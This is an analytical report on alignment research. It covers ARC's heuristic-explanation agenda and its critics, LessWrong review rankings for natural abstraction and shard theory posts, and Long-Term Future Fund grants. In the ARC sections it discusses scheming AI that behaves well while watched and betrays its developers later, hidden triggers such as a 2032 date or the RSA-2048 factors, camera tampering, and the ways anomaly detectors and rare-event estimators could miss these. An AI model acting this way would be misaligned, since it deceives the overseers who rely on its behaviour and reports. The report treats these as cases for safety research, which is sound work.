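One commenter defended ARC's approach by comparing it with gradient descent. Before large language models existed, a sceptic could have asked how training would lead a model to memorise "Obama" but look for a general rule about falling fruit. Researchers never had to answer, because reducing the model's prediction errors settled these trade-offs. The commenter suggested that the right score for explanations might work in the same way, treating as axioms only what the model had learned as axioms. Deliberate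 deception would not be an axiom for the model, so the search would have to find an explanation for it.

Matolcsi replied that training favours simple models that predict well, and such a model could still be scheming. ARC's search would have to reliably explain scheming while ignoring countless other details equally irrelevant to the model's performance. Yet explaining scheming would neither improve that performance nor make the explanation simpler. His reply is convincing, because the comparison shows that optimisation can make complicated trade-offs, but ARC needs particular trade-offs that ordinary training doesn't reward.

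Hilton defended the agenda on different grounds. He thought the best reason to pursue it was an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, as a complete account of how a network works would be, and he saw the two planned uses mainly as test cases. Matolcsi asked for an example of a valuable goal that didn't require solving the problem of brute facts. After talking with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still preferred to work out what an explanation is first, since he expected this to make the problem more concrete.

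Ryan Greenblatt asked whether ARC could restrict itself to purely formal questions. The inputs would come from a second network that turns random numbers into realistic text, rather than from real users, and a third network would define what counts as a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe would then be a mathematical quantity. Matolcsi answered that the generating network must have learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain that network's brute facts instead. Greenblatt accepted this but disputed a further claim, that the generator would make the method require too much compute. He argued that if explaining a network takes only a little compute beyond what training it takes, the same is true of the generator. Matolcsi agreed that compute was not a separate problem.

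### Christiano's revision

In 2026 Christiano gave up the idea that some facts about a computation have no explanation. ARC had previously been willing to treat it as a brute fact that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Like Matolcsi, Christiano now found that position frightening, because someone who accepts the queen's value without explanation could also accept the model's honesty without one. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, if a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, ARC's method should be able to derive that figure from the programs, more accurately than playing out a number of games would.

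ARC also changed the mathematical form of the plan, from a single estimator G(X | π), which estimates a quantity X with the help of an explanation π, to a family of estimators Gₘ(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. If X comes from a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that a single π about as long as the list of parameters will describe the network's structure well enough to answer typical questions about it. A highly specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. The estimator handles the network's many unstructured details by computing for longer, so nobody has to decide in advance which of them to include in π.

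For purely computational systems, this removes Matolcsi's objection about deciding what to explain. But it instead requires a complete account of the network's structure that is at most as long as the network and that a search can find during training. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Work on those steps is at a very early stage. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem about identifying structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

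Christiano accepts that with real data, ARC would still have to choose which facts about the world to learn, ideally roughly the ones the model learned. ARC plans to learn them as the model does, by reducing prediction error, and to prefer simpler facts. This deals well with Matolcsi's concern about treating nice behaviour as a brute fact, because "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the whole model, whereas "Obama" following "Barack" takes a tiny number of parameters. It deals less completely with the example of the apples and the Moon. One law of gravity is simpler than a long list of separate motions, so a preference for simplicity could still lead the search to theories the model doesn't have. Christiano expects ARC to be able to test this part of the plan fairly quickly, but only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

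### Tools and other agents

A model that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works. If it can also search Google or talk to people, its success depends on the contents of the internet and on human nature. ARC told Matolcsi that a heuristic explanation of the model's success would only need to contain as much information about these things as the model does. He objected that this would explain why the model predicts it will succeed, while ARC wanted to explain why it actually succeeds.

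Christiano answers that the explanation will include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator returns correct results, and that ARC will learn these from data. This shows that ARC wants to explain the model's real success. Learning the right facts about calculators, websites and people is part of the problem of real data, on which ARC had done little concrete work by 2026.

Events that depend on other people's goals are harder still to explain. Someone can expect to find food in a shop tomorrow without knowing where the shop buys it or how it gets there, because she relies on the staff being competent and having the job of stocking the shelves. Matolcsi thought any short explanation of real-world events would need steps that appeal to competence and goals in this way, but that too large a step would ruin the explanation. Suppose the whole explanation is that a very competent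 AI wants the cameras in a vault to show a diamond. This predicts the same footage whether the AI guards the diamond or steals it and tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would decide which steps were acceptable.

Matolcsi raised the same problem about an AI that builds another AI, or hires people, to guard the vault. Christiano agreed that nobody could then be certain the new AI was aligned. He wrote that ARC promises only a way to align systems built in the current paradigm, not that every future system will be safe. That is a reasonable limit for one research group, but it leaves open Matolcsi's original question of how much of an explanation may rest on the goals of the AI being evaluated.

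### Detecting abnormal reasons

The diamond example comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which is about how to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposed explaining why the cameras show the diamond across a large set of trustworthy examples, then raising an alarm when they show it for a different reason.

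Matolcsi's main objection was that harmless novelty would cause false alarms. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond is safe, but for a reason nothing like those in the examples. ARC's researchers agreed that cases this strange would cause false alarms. Matolcsi thought much more ordinary cases would too, such as a robber with an unfamiliar drill, but he conceded that nobody could settle the matter without a working algorithm.

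He also worried about the opposite error. A scheming AI behaves well during training to serve its long-term plans, and later betrays its developers to serve the same plans. In one sense, it does both for its usual reason. If a detector's definition of "the usual reason" is broad enough to include nanobots, it might also include the betrayal.

To separate tampering from harmless novelty, ARC suggested deleting parts of the AI's plan. Deleting half of an honest plan may let the robber succeed, but all the cameras will show that the diamond is gone. If the plan involves tampering, deleting half of it may leave one camera showing a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi liked the idea but found a counterexample. If the robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends each of them, deleting half of the AI's defence also makes the cameras show different things, so the test wrongly suggests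 that an honest AI is tampering. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. Matolcsi also didn't see why the test needed heuristic explanations, since researchers can already disturb a model's inputs or internal activity and look for inconsistent results.

ARC often studied an easier version in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answers, and the task is to detect when a faster, untrusted model will depart from them. Matolcsi thought even this was hopeless in the worst case. The trusted model might be an exhaustive search through every line of play in chess, and the untrusted one a strong neural network. The two would often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's internal activity to parts of the search.

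By 2026 ARC had mostly set this use aside. Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to describe how it would work. Some of his colleagues were still optimistic. Christiano hadn't abandoned the idea either, but thought ARC had to find explanations before it could try to use them this way.

Researchers outside ARC have tried to detect anomalies in a model's internal activity without waiting for ARC's explanations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag cases that differed substantially from those in the training environment. The "quirky" models had been deliberately trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked well across all the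 models and tasks. This supports Matolcsi's guess that ARC's ideas might at least inspire useful techniques. It doesn't test his objections to the full proposal, because the detectors were statistical and didn't use explanations of why the models normally gave their answers.

### Estimating rare failures

If an evaluator can run a model on only 10,000 inputs and sees no catastrophe, she can't tell whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. The difference matters if the model will handle billions of requests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure might be extremely rare in tests but common later.

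ARC hoped to estimate these probabilities by breaking a rare event into less rare parts. Matolcsi imagined an AI that turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in one in 5,000 prompts and the three are independent, all three will appear together in about one in 125 billion. But if a tenth of the extremely unkind prompts also have the other two properties, the true rate is one in 50,000, which is 2.5 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, so studying the model may not reveal it.

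ARC held that an estimate only has to be as good as the information in the model allows. Matolcsi thought this standard was reasonable but that it made the estimates much less useful, since a model usually contains no information about how often users will provoke it. Under the revised plan, ARC would learn about the inputs from data. Winer argued that this is safe because nothing has shaped nature to fool people, as gradient descent may have shaped the model. His argument justifies sampling the prompts, but two examples of each property still can't show how often all three occur together, so an estimator has to make assumptions about the distribution.

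Developers could instead use the estimate as a training signal. An attacker would look for distributions of inputs on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is relatively high, and training would then reduce that estimate. Matolcsi considered this promising for simple tools but expected it to fail against a determined schemer. In an example he credits to Christiano, an AI behaves perfectly until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorise. Any distribution that people could write today would give the right factors an astronomically small probability, so the AI's dangerous behaviour would add too little to the estimate to be distinguished from noise. ARC acknowledged the problem, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

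His deepest doubt was whether anyone could make such estimates. His example was the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely ways to reach that ending.

The experiments available to him used much simpler events. ARC's *Low probability estimation in language models* tried to estimate how often a small transformer would rank a particular word, or piece of a word, as the most likely to come next. Hilton's team compared two approaches on models with one to four layers. Importance sampling favours inputs that make the target more likely, then corrects the estimate for that bias. Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's ideas, fits a simple distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates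 how often that distribution would produce the target.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) reports average errors for two of the models over eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text.

| Method | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Best activation extrapolation | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling, first version | 2.22 | 3.23 |
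| Importance sampling, second version | 3.29 | 3.16 |

The best activation method outperformed naive sampling. It also beat one version of importance sampling in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and input, but it never came first. Matolcsi called the paper a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one, and ARC acknowledged in its own overview that its method had done worse than searching for inputs. ARC still had a theoretical argument for its approach, because no search will find a trigger hidden behind a cryptographic function.

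Later work suggests that importance sampling has problems even without cryptography. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that it often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets, and so estimates their probability as zero. Removing the correlations between a model's internal activations makes it easier to treat them as independent, but they can still depend on one another in other ways, and the estimates for rare events tend to be too high. An auditor would miss a real danger because of a zero estimate and waste time because of a high one, so the ranking of the methods depends partly on how the scoring weighs the two errors. The 2026 paper breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and estimates the chance of each step given the one before, without assuming that the steps are independent.

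### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted its nearer target of predicting a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) calls this the matching sampling principle.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. ARC's estimator has to match this in a similar amount of time, with the help of an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own size. In its first version, the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, c, chosen at random. If m(c) and v(c) are the mean and variance of the network's output for a given c, and G(c) is the estimate, the requirement is

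E[(G(c) − m(c))²] ≤ ε² · E[v(c)]

where both averages are over c. A single explanation can't list the answers for every c, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple argument predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. Random sampling would suggest an average of about 1. Without a further explanation, a mechanistic estimator must estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for large n. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't use it until somebody supplies it. The rule makes sense if the network may be behaving well only while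 people are watching, but it also means that a mechanistic estimator can be far less accurate than sampling when its explanation is incomplete.

By late 2025 ARC had an algorithm that competed with sampling at estimating the size of the region where several random half-spaces overlap. It also had a promising method for random-weight multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the finished MLP method, which followed in 2026. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's means, variances and more complicated correlations from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input. For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, its running time grows as n/ε² when the required error ε is small enough, compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

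The best versions of the algorithm also beat sampling in practice, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. The gain was even greater for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. N samples would be essentially useless for estimating probabilities that small.

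These results don't reverse the 2024 loss to importance sampling, because ARC compared the new algorithm with plain random sampling, which its earlier method had also beaten. The problem is also easier because the networks are untrained, so they contain none of the learned structure that the agenda is meant to explain, and the explanation π is empty. A reader of *ARC progress update* asked whether ARC knew of an existing theorem that wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes, a well-understood kind of random function. An ARC researcher who had done much of the work on MLPs replied that trained deep networks don't have this property and that he would like to work on that problem soon. The algorithm also gets worse as networks get deeper, and it often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't optimised it for computer hardware. When ARC used its estimates to train one small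 network to imitate another, the method worked but did no better than ordinary training.

ARC then ran a public contest on the problem, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to estimate the average activity in random networks with 32 layers, where ARC's algorithm should be weaker, and were scored on both accuracy and how little compute they used. One entrant submitted a sampling method with carefully chosen sample points. An efficient estimator could therefore win without being mechanistic in ARC's sense.

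To answer Matolcsi, ARC would need results on trained networks. He had said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a single method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC hasn't yet published such a method. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer of weights is trained, but it hadn't solved even that case.

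## How LessWrong's annual review received natural abstraction and shard theory posts

In LessWrong's annual review, users judge whether posts they read a year or two ago have stayed useful. That is easier to judge than whether the four agendas were right, which is what the critics discussed so far wanted to know. LessWrong describes the process as "kind of like our site's peer review process", but nobody assigns the reviewers, and authors often review their own posts.

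### Nominations, reviews and votes

Each round opens around the start of December and covers posts from the previous calendar year, so posts are between about eleven months and almost two years old when their round begins. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* gives the rules for the round covering posts written in 2023. Users cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and posts with at least two positive votes go forward. Anyone can then write reviews for four weeks. Posts with at least one review go on the final ballot, and voting lasts two weeks. Only people whose accounts dated from before 2023 could vote in that round, so nobody could join the site to vote for a particular post.

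Voters can rate a post 1 ("it was good"), 4 ("quite important") or 9 ("a crucial piece of intellectual progress"), and they can also vote against it. A rating of n uses n(n+1)/2 of a voter's 500 points, so these three ratings use 1, 10 and 45 points. If a voter uses more than 500 points, the site scales down all of their votes.

A voter can therefore use 45 points to give one post a 9 or to give forty-five posts a 1 each. This discourages people from giving every favourite a 9, but only if they vote on a lot of posts. Someone who rates five posts can give each a 9 and still have 275 points left. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, 408 people voted in that round, and only 161 of them cast the six votes the organisers had asked for.

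Some people's votes also count for more. Until the review of 2022 posts, the site tripled the votes of users with at least 1,000 karma, the points other users give their posts and comments. Since then it has multiplied each vote by a weight that rises slowly with karma. Regular users soon reach a weight of about 6, most long-term members have 8 or 9, and a few have as much as 14. A member with a weight of 8 who gives a post a 9 adds 72 to its total. Matching that would take 72 newcomers with a weight of 1 who rate the post good, or 18 who rate it quite important. A post can therefore finish high because many readers liked it or because a few established members thought it crucial.

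The top 50 posts go on a page called "Best of LessWrong", and for the first three rounds the organisers also printed a selection as books. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* announced $800 for each of the top two posts, but the main reward is new readers. These readers may also see objections, because the site displays any review with at least 10 karma alongside a winning post. For example, the winning post for 2023 was about AI control, which means getting useful work safely from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their developers. Wentworth argued in a review that such research addresses only a small part of the risk, and the site now displays his review with the post.

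### The first natural abstraction posts

Wentworth's April 2021 announcement that he would test the natural abstraction hypothesis finished 90th among the 149 posts in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. It is listed at 89 because the results pages number the winner 0. His post on the Telephone theorem finished 105th and his September progress update 120th. *The Plan*, which set out his overall research strategy, finished 22nd.

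The announcement received one review, from a reader outside the project. The reviewer called the project very worthy and the post a decent introduction, but thought beginners would find it hard to follow. The reviewer also couldn't tell how the testing would work in detail, or what would count as success or failure. On the September update, the reviewer had little to add beyond advice to wait for the final results. Jenner and colleagues, who published their critique about six weeks after this round ended, also found that Wentworth had reported no major test.

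A longer comment under the announcement, which LessWrong doesn't count as a review, raised a more fundamental problem. A short summary of a system can't predict all its details, so it can predict only other summaries. For example, the speed of one gear predicts the speed of the next, but not the positions of the next gear's atoms. A researcher who counts this as a success has already decided that speeds are worth predicting. The commenter objected that the researcher would need to know the right abstractions before testing whether something was one.

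The later definition of natural latents avoids part of this circularity because it doesn't require listing in advance what is worth predicting, though someone still has to choose how to divide the system into parts.

The commenter also thought that Wentworth was claiming more than he needed to. If researchers had an instrument that could find the abstractions in any system, they could use it to locate the concept of human values and point an AI at that concept, even if the AI would never have formed it by itself. On this view, the claim that many kinds of mind converge matters mainly for the hope that alignment might happen by default. The commenter was willing to give up that hope, as long as researchers could still achieve alignment by design.

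Wentworth's essays again did better than his technical posts the following year. His post arguing that researchers could align an AI by finding its internal search process and pointing it at the right concept finished 40th among those from 2022. The proposal depends on the AI having recognisable concepts. His yearly update to *The Plan* finished 83rd, although it had 239 karma.

### Jenner's review of his own critique

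The critique by Jenner, Lang and Chan finished 14th of the 214 posts listed for 2023, and *Natural Latents: The Math* by Wentworth and Lorell finished 17th. LessWrong lists three reviews for the critique and two for the post on natural latents.

Kosoy, a theorist with a rival agenda, called the critique a great review of the research's strengths and weaknesses, and added her own objection that the theory ignored learning. Jenner thought the critique was a very good summary and good criticism, but he was less sure that it had been useful.

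Jenner was proudest of how the post divided the hypothesis into separate claims. He thought this was clearer than anything written before, because readers could see which claims were obviously true, which were bold and which were supported by theorems. Wentworth had seemed mostly happy with the division. Jenner also stood by the criticisms, and said the gaps they identified were important and might not be obvious to readers of Wentworth's posts.

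Jenner regretted that he and his co-authors hadn't conveyed their overall opinion of the work or their central disagreements with Wentworth. He and Wentworth had hardly seemed to disagree in the comments. Yet Jenner still found Wentworth's writing about the agenda "wildly more optimistic" than his own views, and thought the critique hadn't made this difference clear enough.

Jenner had written the critique partly because many junior researchers seemed excited about natural abstractions, and some were too optimistic about the agenda's progress and promise. He wanted to correct their view and make it easier for people to start working on the problem. By the time of the review, he had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less, so both purposes mattered less. He gave this as the main reason the critique was of limited use.

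Jenner offered several guesses about why interest in natural abstractions had fallen. Wentworth was writing somewhat less about the subject than he had at his peak. He had also stopped mentoring for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, so newcomers no longer met his ideas there. Other kinds of research had attracted a lot of excitement. Jenner named evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave; AI control; and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. He added that many people might have become more pessimistic about natural abstractions without saying so in public, or that his impression of the decline might be wrong.

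Posting about natural abstraction on LessWrong seems to have declined after 2023. The site's page on the topic lists 32 posts from 2023, 17 from 2024 and 8 from 2025. Eight of the 2023 posts and five of the 2024 posts are one user's links to outside material, but without them the counts still fall from 24 to 12 to 8. The counts are rough because users choose which posts to tag.

The results also fit Jenner's guess about competition. The winning post was about control, and a post proposing model organisms as a new research field finished 16th, between his critique and *Natural Latents: The Math*. But the high places of two posts on natural abstractions are hard to reconcile with a general loss of confidence among voters. Long-standing members had probably read Wentworth for years, whereas Jenner was thinking mostly of newcomers, whose votes carry little weight. This evidence doesn't separate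 people who had judged the agenda unpromising from people who had never encountered it.

Jenner still thought careful summaries and critiques could be a very good use of time, and that writing this one had been reasonable given what he knew. If he did it again, he would focus on a few key points and try less hard to be comprehensive.

### Shard theory's results

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* covers the year in which Pope and Turner published most of their posts on shard theory. Of the 168 posts on the final ballot, 161 received a positive vote total. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* finished fifth. *The shard theory of human values*, the main statement of the theory, finished 49th of the 50 winners.

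Three other posts from the same sequence were on the list. The highest, in 13th place, was Turner's argument against dividing alignment into two problems: choosing a perfect objective and getting an AI to adopt it. A post on learning about alignment from human minds finished 44th, and Turner's post arguing that the genome can't directly specify people's values finished 146th. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, won a $50 prize for his review of that last post.

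The essay on reward probably did best because a reader can use it without believing in shards. It warns against assuming that a system trained with reward will want reward, a point Chan accepted despite his doubts about shards. A shorter post by Sam Ringer, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, made a similar point and finished 39th, ten places above the post on the full theory. Turner's title had also become shorthand for the point. In the next year's round, a reviewer of an unrelated post cited it in parentheses as a reason to doubt one of that post's claims.

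Voters, who were rating posts roughly on their lasting usefulness, ranked Turner's essay fifth in January 2024. Turner later withdrew one of its arguments, but its distinction between pursuing reward and doing whatever reward reinforced is still useful.

### Critiques and their targets

The two agendas had opposite results when a critique and the work it criticised were both on the list.

| Post | Written by | Year | Position |
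|---|---|---|---|
| *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro* | Proponent | 2021 | 90th of 149 |
| *The Telephone Theorem* | Proponent | 2021 | 105th of 149 |
| *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* | Proponent | 2021 | 120th of 149 |
| *Reward is not the optimization target* | Proponent | 2022 | 5th of 161 |
| *The shard theory of human values* | Proponents | 2022 | 49th of 161 |
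| *Contra shard theory* | Critic | 2022 | 117th of 161 |
| *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* | Critics | 2023 | 14th of 214 |
| *Natural Latents: The Math* | Proponents | 2023 | 17th of 214 |

The critique of natural abstractions ranked far above the posts it mainly examined, but those competed in a different year, against different posts and under different vote weights. The only direct comparison is with *Natural Latents: The Math*, which finished three places lower. Wentworth and Lorell published it nine months after the critique, so it was one of the responses to the critique rather than one of its targets. The critique was also the clearest available introduction to the agenda, so people who wanted to work on natural abstractions had good reason to vote for it.

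Voters ranked Soares's reply to Turner 68 places below the main statement of shard theory. They still preferred the reply to the plan it answered, Turner's proposal for building an AI that values diamonds, which isn't on the list. Soares's post was much narrower than Jenner's, and a reader who hadn't followed the argument about diamonds would have had little use for it.

Other critiques discussed earlier don't appear in the results. Chan's restatement of shard theory is missing from 2022, and Soares's review of Wentworth's research is missing from 2023. Soares's post has 175 karma, more than the 131 for *Natural Latents: The Math*, but it didn't reach the final ballot because nobody wrote the required review of it. Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory is also missing.

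Posts by supporters of developmental interpretability did better. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* puts Hoogland's introduction to singular learning theory 42nd and the agenda's founding post 53rd, three places below the cutoff for the page of winners. Kosoy reviewed the founding post and called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment. She liked that its researchers were trying to understand deep learning directly, with a powerful mathematical tool and a good balance of theory and experiment. Her description of her own agenda, on the same ballot, finished 47th.

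A reviewer recommended Hoogland's introduction but questioned one technical remark. The theory's smoothness assumption fails for networks built from ReLUs, a common component with a sharp corner, and Hoogland had written that this seemed unimportant. Researchers can study networks with smooth components instead, but the reviewer suspected that the learning coefficient would then be harder to calculate. Skalse had treated the failure of the assumption as a serious objection.

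### How much a position can show

The differences between neighbouring positions are often small. The organiser who awarded the 2021 prizes saw two posts that stood out, six or seven behind them, and then a smooth decline with no obvious cutoff. Wentworth's posts at 90th, 105th and 120th were all in that decline. The line at 50 is arbitrary too, so it doesn't reveal much about the main post on shard theory, which is among the winners, or the one on developmental interpretability.

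Few people vote on each post. Voters cast 5,007 votes in the 2022 round, or about 30 for each post on the final ballot. The 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma were a little over a third of the electorate, but they cast 56% of the votes. The site tripled the weight of their votes, so they would have had about 79% of the influence if they voted as strongly as everyone else. Their experience may make them better judges, but they have also spent the most time in the community where these agendas began.

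Some votes don't reflect an opinion of the post. In a comment on *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, one reader pointed out that a voter can gain a little influence by giving many posts a −1, which makes her positive votes stand out. The reader vaguely remembered people saying they did this, and thought it explained why nearly every post had a few negative votes.

Even fewer people wrote reviews. There were 100 reviewers for 2023 posts, and the organisers singled out Ryan Greenblatt, Wentworth and Steven Byrnes for praise. The next round had 94 reviewers, and the organisers gave special thanks to Kosoy. All four have proposed or criticised one of the agendas, so their reviews are well informed but don't add independent opinions.

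LessWrong's organisers suggest that reviewers consider whether a post's claims are accurate and whether a reader could test some part of it. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of 2024's posts, presents the review as a check on ideas that seemed exciting when they were new. It also acknowledges that most questions on the site can't be settled by quick, decisive experiments, as disputes in some other fields can.

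One reader replied that the review was badly designed for finding errors because nobody was trying to prove the posts wrong, and proposed an "anti-review" to identify once-popular posts that turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Another user answered that anyone could already find such posts by comparing their karma with their results. But this comparison doesn't show whether readers rejected a post or forgot it. Wentworth's project announcement looks like a disappointment by this measure, because it has 168 karma and finished 90th. Soares's review of Wentworth's research looks even worse, but it failed to reach the ballot only because nobody reviewed it.

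The rules also discourage some criticism. A post with no reviews drops out, but a critic who writes the first review puts it on the final ballot, where its admirers can vote for it. The critic might do better to say nothing. A reader suggested not counting critical reviews towards the review requirement. A user replied that a new review also brings a post back to the front page, where it may attract people who like it.

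### Posts from 2024 and 2025

Natural abstractions had largely disappeared from the review by the next round, which closed in early 2026. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports 363 voters and 196 posts with at least one review and a positive total. LessWrong's page on natural abstraction lists no reviews for any of its 17 posts from 2024. These include *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, which explained the newer theory with less mathematics, and Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique published about a year before he helped find the error in Wentworth and Lorell's proof. Even Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which had the most karma of any post on the page (291), had no reviews.

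The review of 2025 posts had not opened by early October 2026. LessWrong has started each of the past seven rounds between 21 November and 5 December, so nominations should begin around the start of December 2026. Eligible posts will include Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 post on natural latents, Wentworth's latest update to *The Plan*, published on 31 December 2025, and *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, whose main claim Gillen and Harwood refuted.

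Matolcsi's three posts about ARC will also be eligible. ARC's earlier report on eliciting latent knowledge, which posed the problem of an AI that tampers with the cameras, finished fourth among the 2021 posts. But no post setting out ARC's heuristic explanations agenda appears in the results for 2022 or 2023.

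## Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Grantmakers, unlike LessWrong's voters, usually have to decide before the work exists, so they give more weight to the applicant's record and less to the theory. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) both funded people working on natural abstractions, shard theory and developmental interpretability. LTFF published reasons for some of these grants, while SFF published only the amounts.

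### How the Long-Term Future Fund decides

LTFF's managers score applications, and those with a conflict of interest don't vote. The manager who evaluated a grant then writes the public explanation, if there is one. The fund shows each report to the grantee before publishing it and considers the grantee's preferences, so managers have some incentive to leave out harsh opinions.

These reports became rarer and shorter. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) announced that public reports were now optional for grantees. In their next report, on the second half of 2021, Bergal and colleagues said they had more grants to describe and little time, so they would probably give most future grants a single sentence. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on them.

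In late 2021 the LTFF accepted 54% of applications, not counting those it rejected without a full evaluation. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the rate on the same basis was 50.0% over the following sixteen months, or 37.4% of all applications. So the fund must have rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation and accepted half of the rest. These rates cover everything the fund supports, including work on pandemics, so the rate for alignment theory could differ. But an application clearly didn't have to be better than most of the others that were fully evaluated to receive a grant.

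The size of a grant is even weaker evidence of what the managers thought of the research. The managers often start from about 70% of what the applicant could earn in industry, then adjust for the applicant's record and request. Alex Turner's $220,000 grant in 2023 was more than six times John Wentworth's $35,000 grant in 2021, but this doesn't mean that the managers thought more highly of shard theory. The fund also raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, as money became scarcer. The new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

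### The 2021 grant to Wentworth

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) gives the fullest explanation of any grant for work on natural abstractions. The fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one didn't score it. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote up the reasons for the grant.

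Hubinger found the research exciting. His favourite of Wentworth's posts was *Alignment By Default*, which argued that a trained model might turn out aligned without special effort if the hypothesis was true. Hubinger thought that whether this was true mattered a great deal for AI safety strategy. He also expected a better understanding of abstraction to help researchers work out what happens inside models.

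His only stated doubt, an important one, was that he didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much about whether alignment would happen by default. He took the importance of the question as a sign that the work was "pointed in the right direction", but didn't describe the tools, explain how the test would work or name a result that would count against the hypothesis. He also didn't say whether anyone had checked Wentworth's mathematics, which became the main target of the critiques two years later.

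Hubinger then wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if the current project hadn't excited him. He wanted to give researchers who had already done good work "a sort of tenure", so that they could pursue ideas that other people found unpromising. He used the same argument elsewhere in the report to recommend a $3,273 grant to somebody assisting another researcher, Michael Cohen, even though he suspected that the guarantees in Cohen's work would break down in deep learning. The other managers may have weighed Wentworth's past work and his current project differently, but they published only their scores.

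Hubinger based his view of that record on the posts he had read and the opinions of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who were both very positive. They also worked at MIRI, whose researchers he considered good judges of this kind of theory. They probably were, but all three favourable opinions came from one small institute whose members broadly agreed about which problems were worth solving.

Money was also easy to find in 2021. Hubinger wrote in the same report that he didn't think AI safety was very short of funding. A fund manager who believes this can fund a promising researcher without asking whether someone else would use the money better.

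### Wentworth's later funding

Later in 2021 Hubinger recommended another $50,000 for six months of Wentworth's general research. A private donor funded this grant because LTFF thought such open-ended work might include things a charity wasn't allowed to fund. In a two-sentence explanation, Hubinger said he had been consistently impressed with Wentworth's work and thought Wentworth was experienced enough to choose his own projects. He didn't mention the hypothesis or whether the tools from the first grant had worked. Wentworth had published no major test by then, so a manager who made renewal depend on results would have had few results to judge.

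In the same period Oliver Habryka, another manager, recommended $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Habryka knew little about Eziz but wanted more people to work with Wentworth, whose research seemed to him among the most promising in alignment. Habryka praised the research itself more highly than Hubinger did in his second note, but gave no argument for his view.

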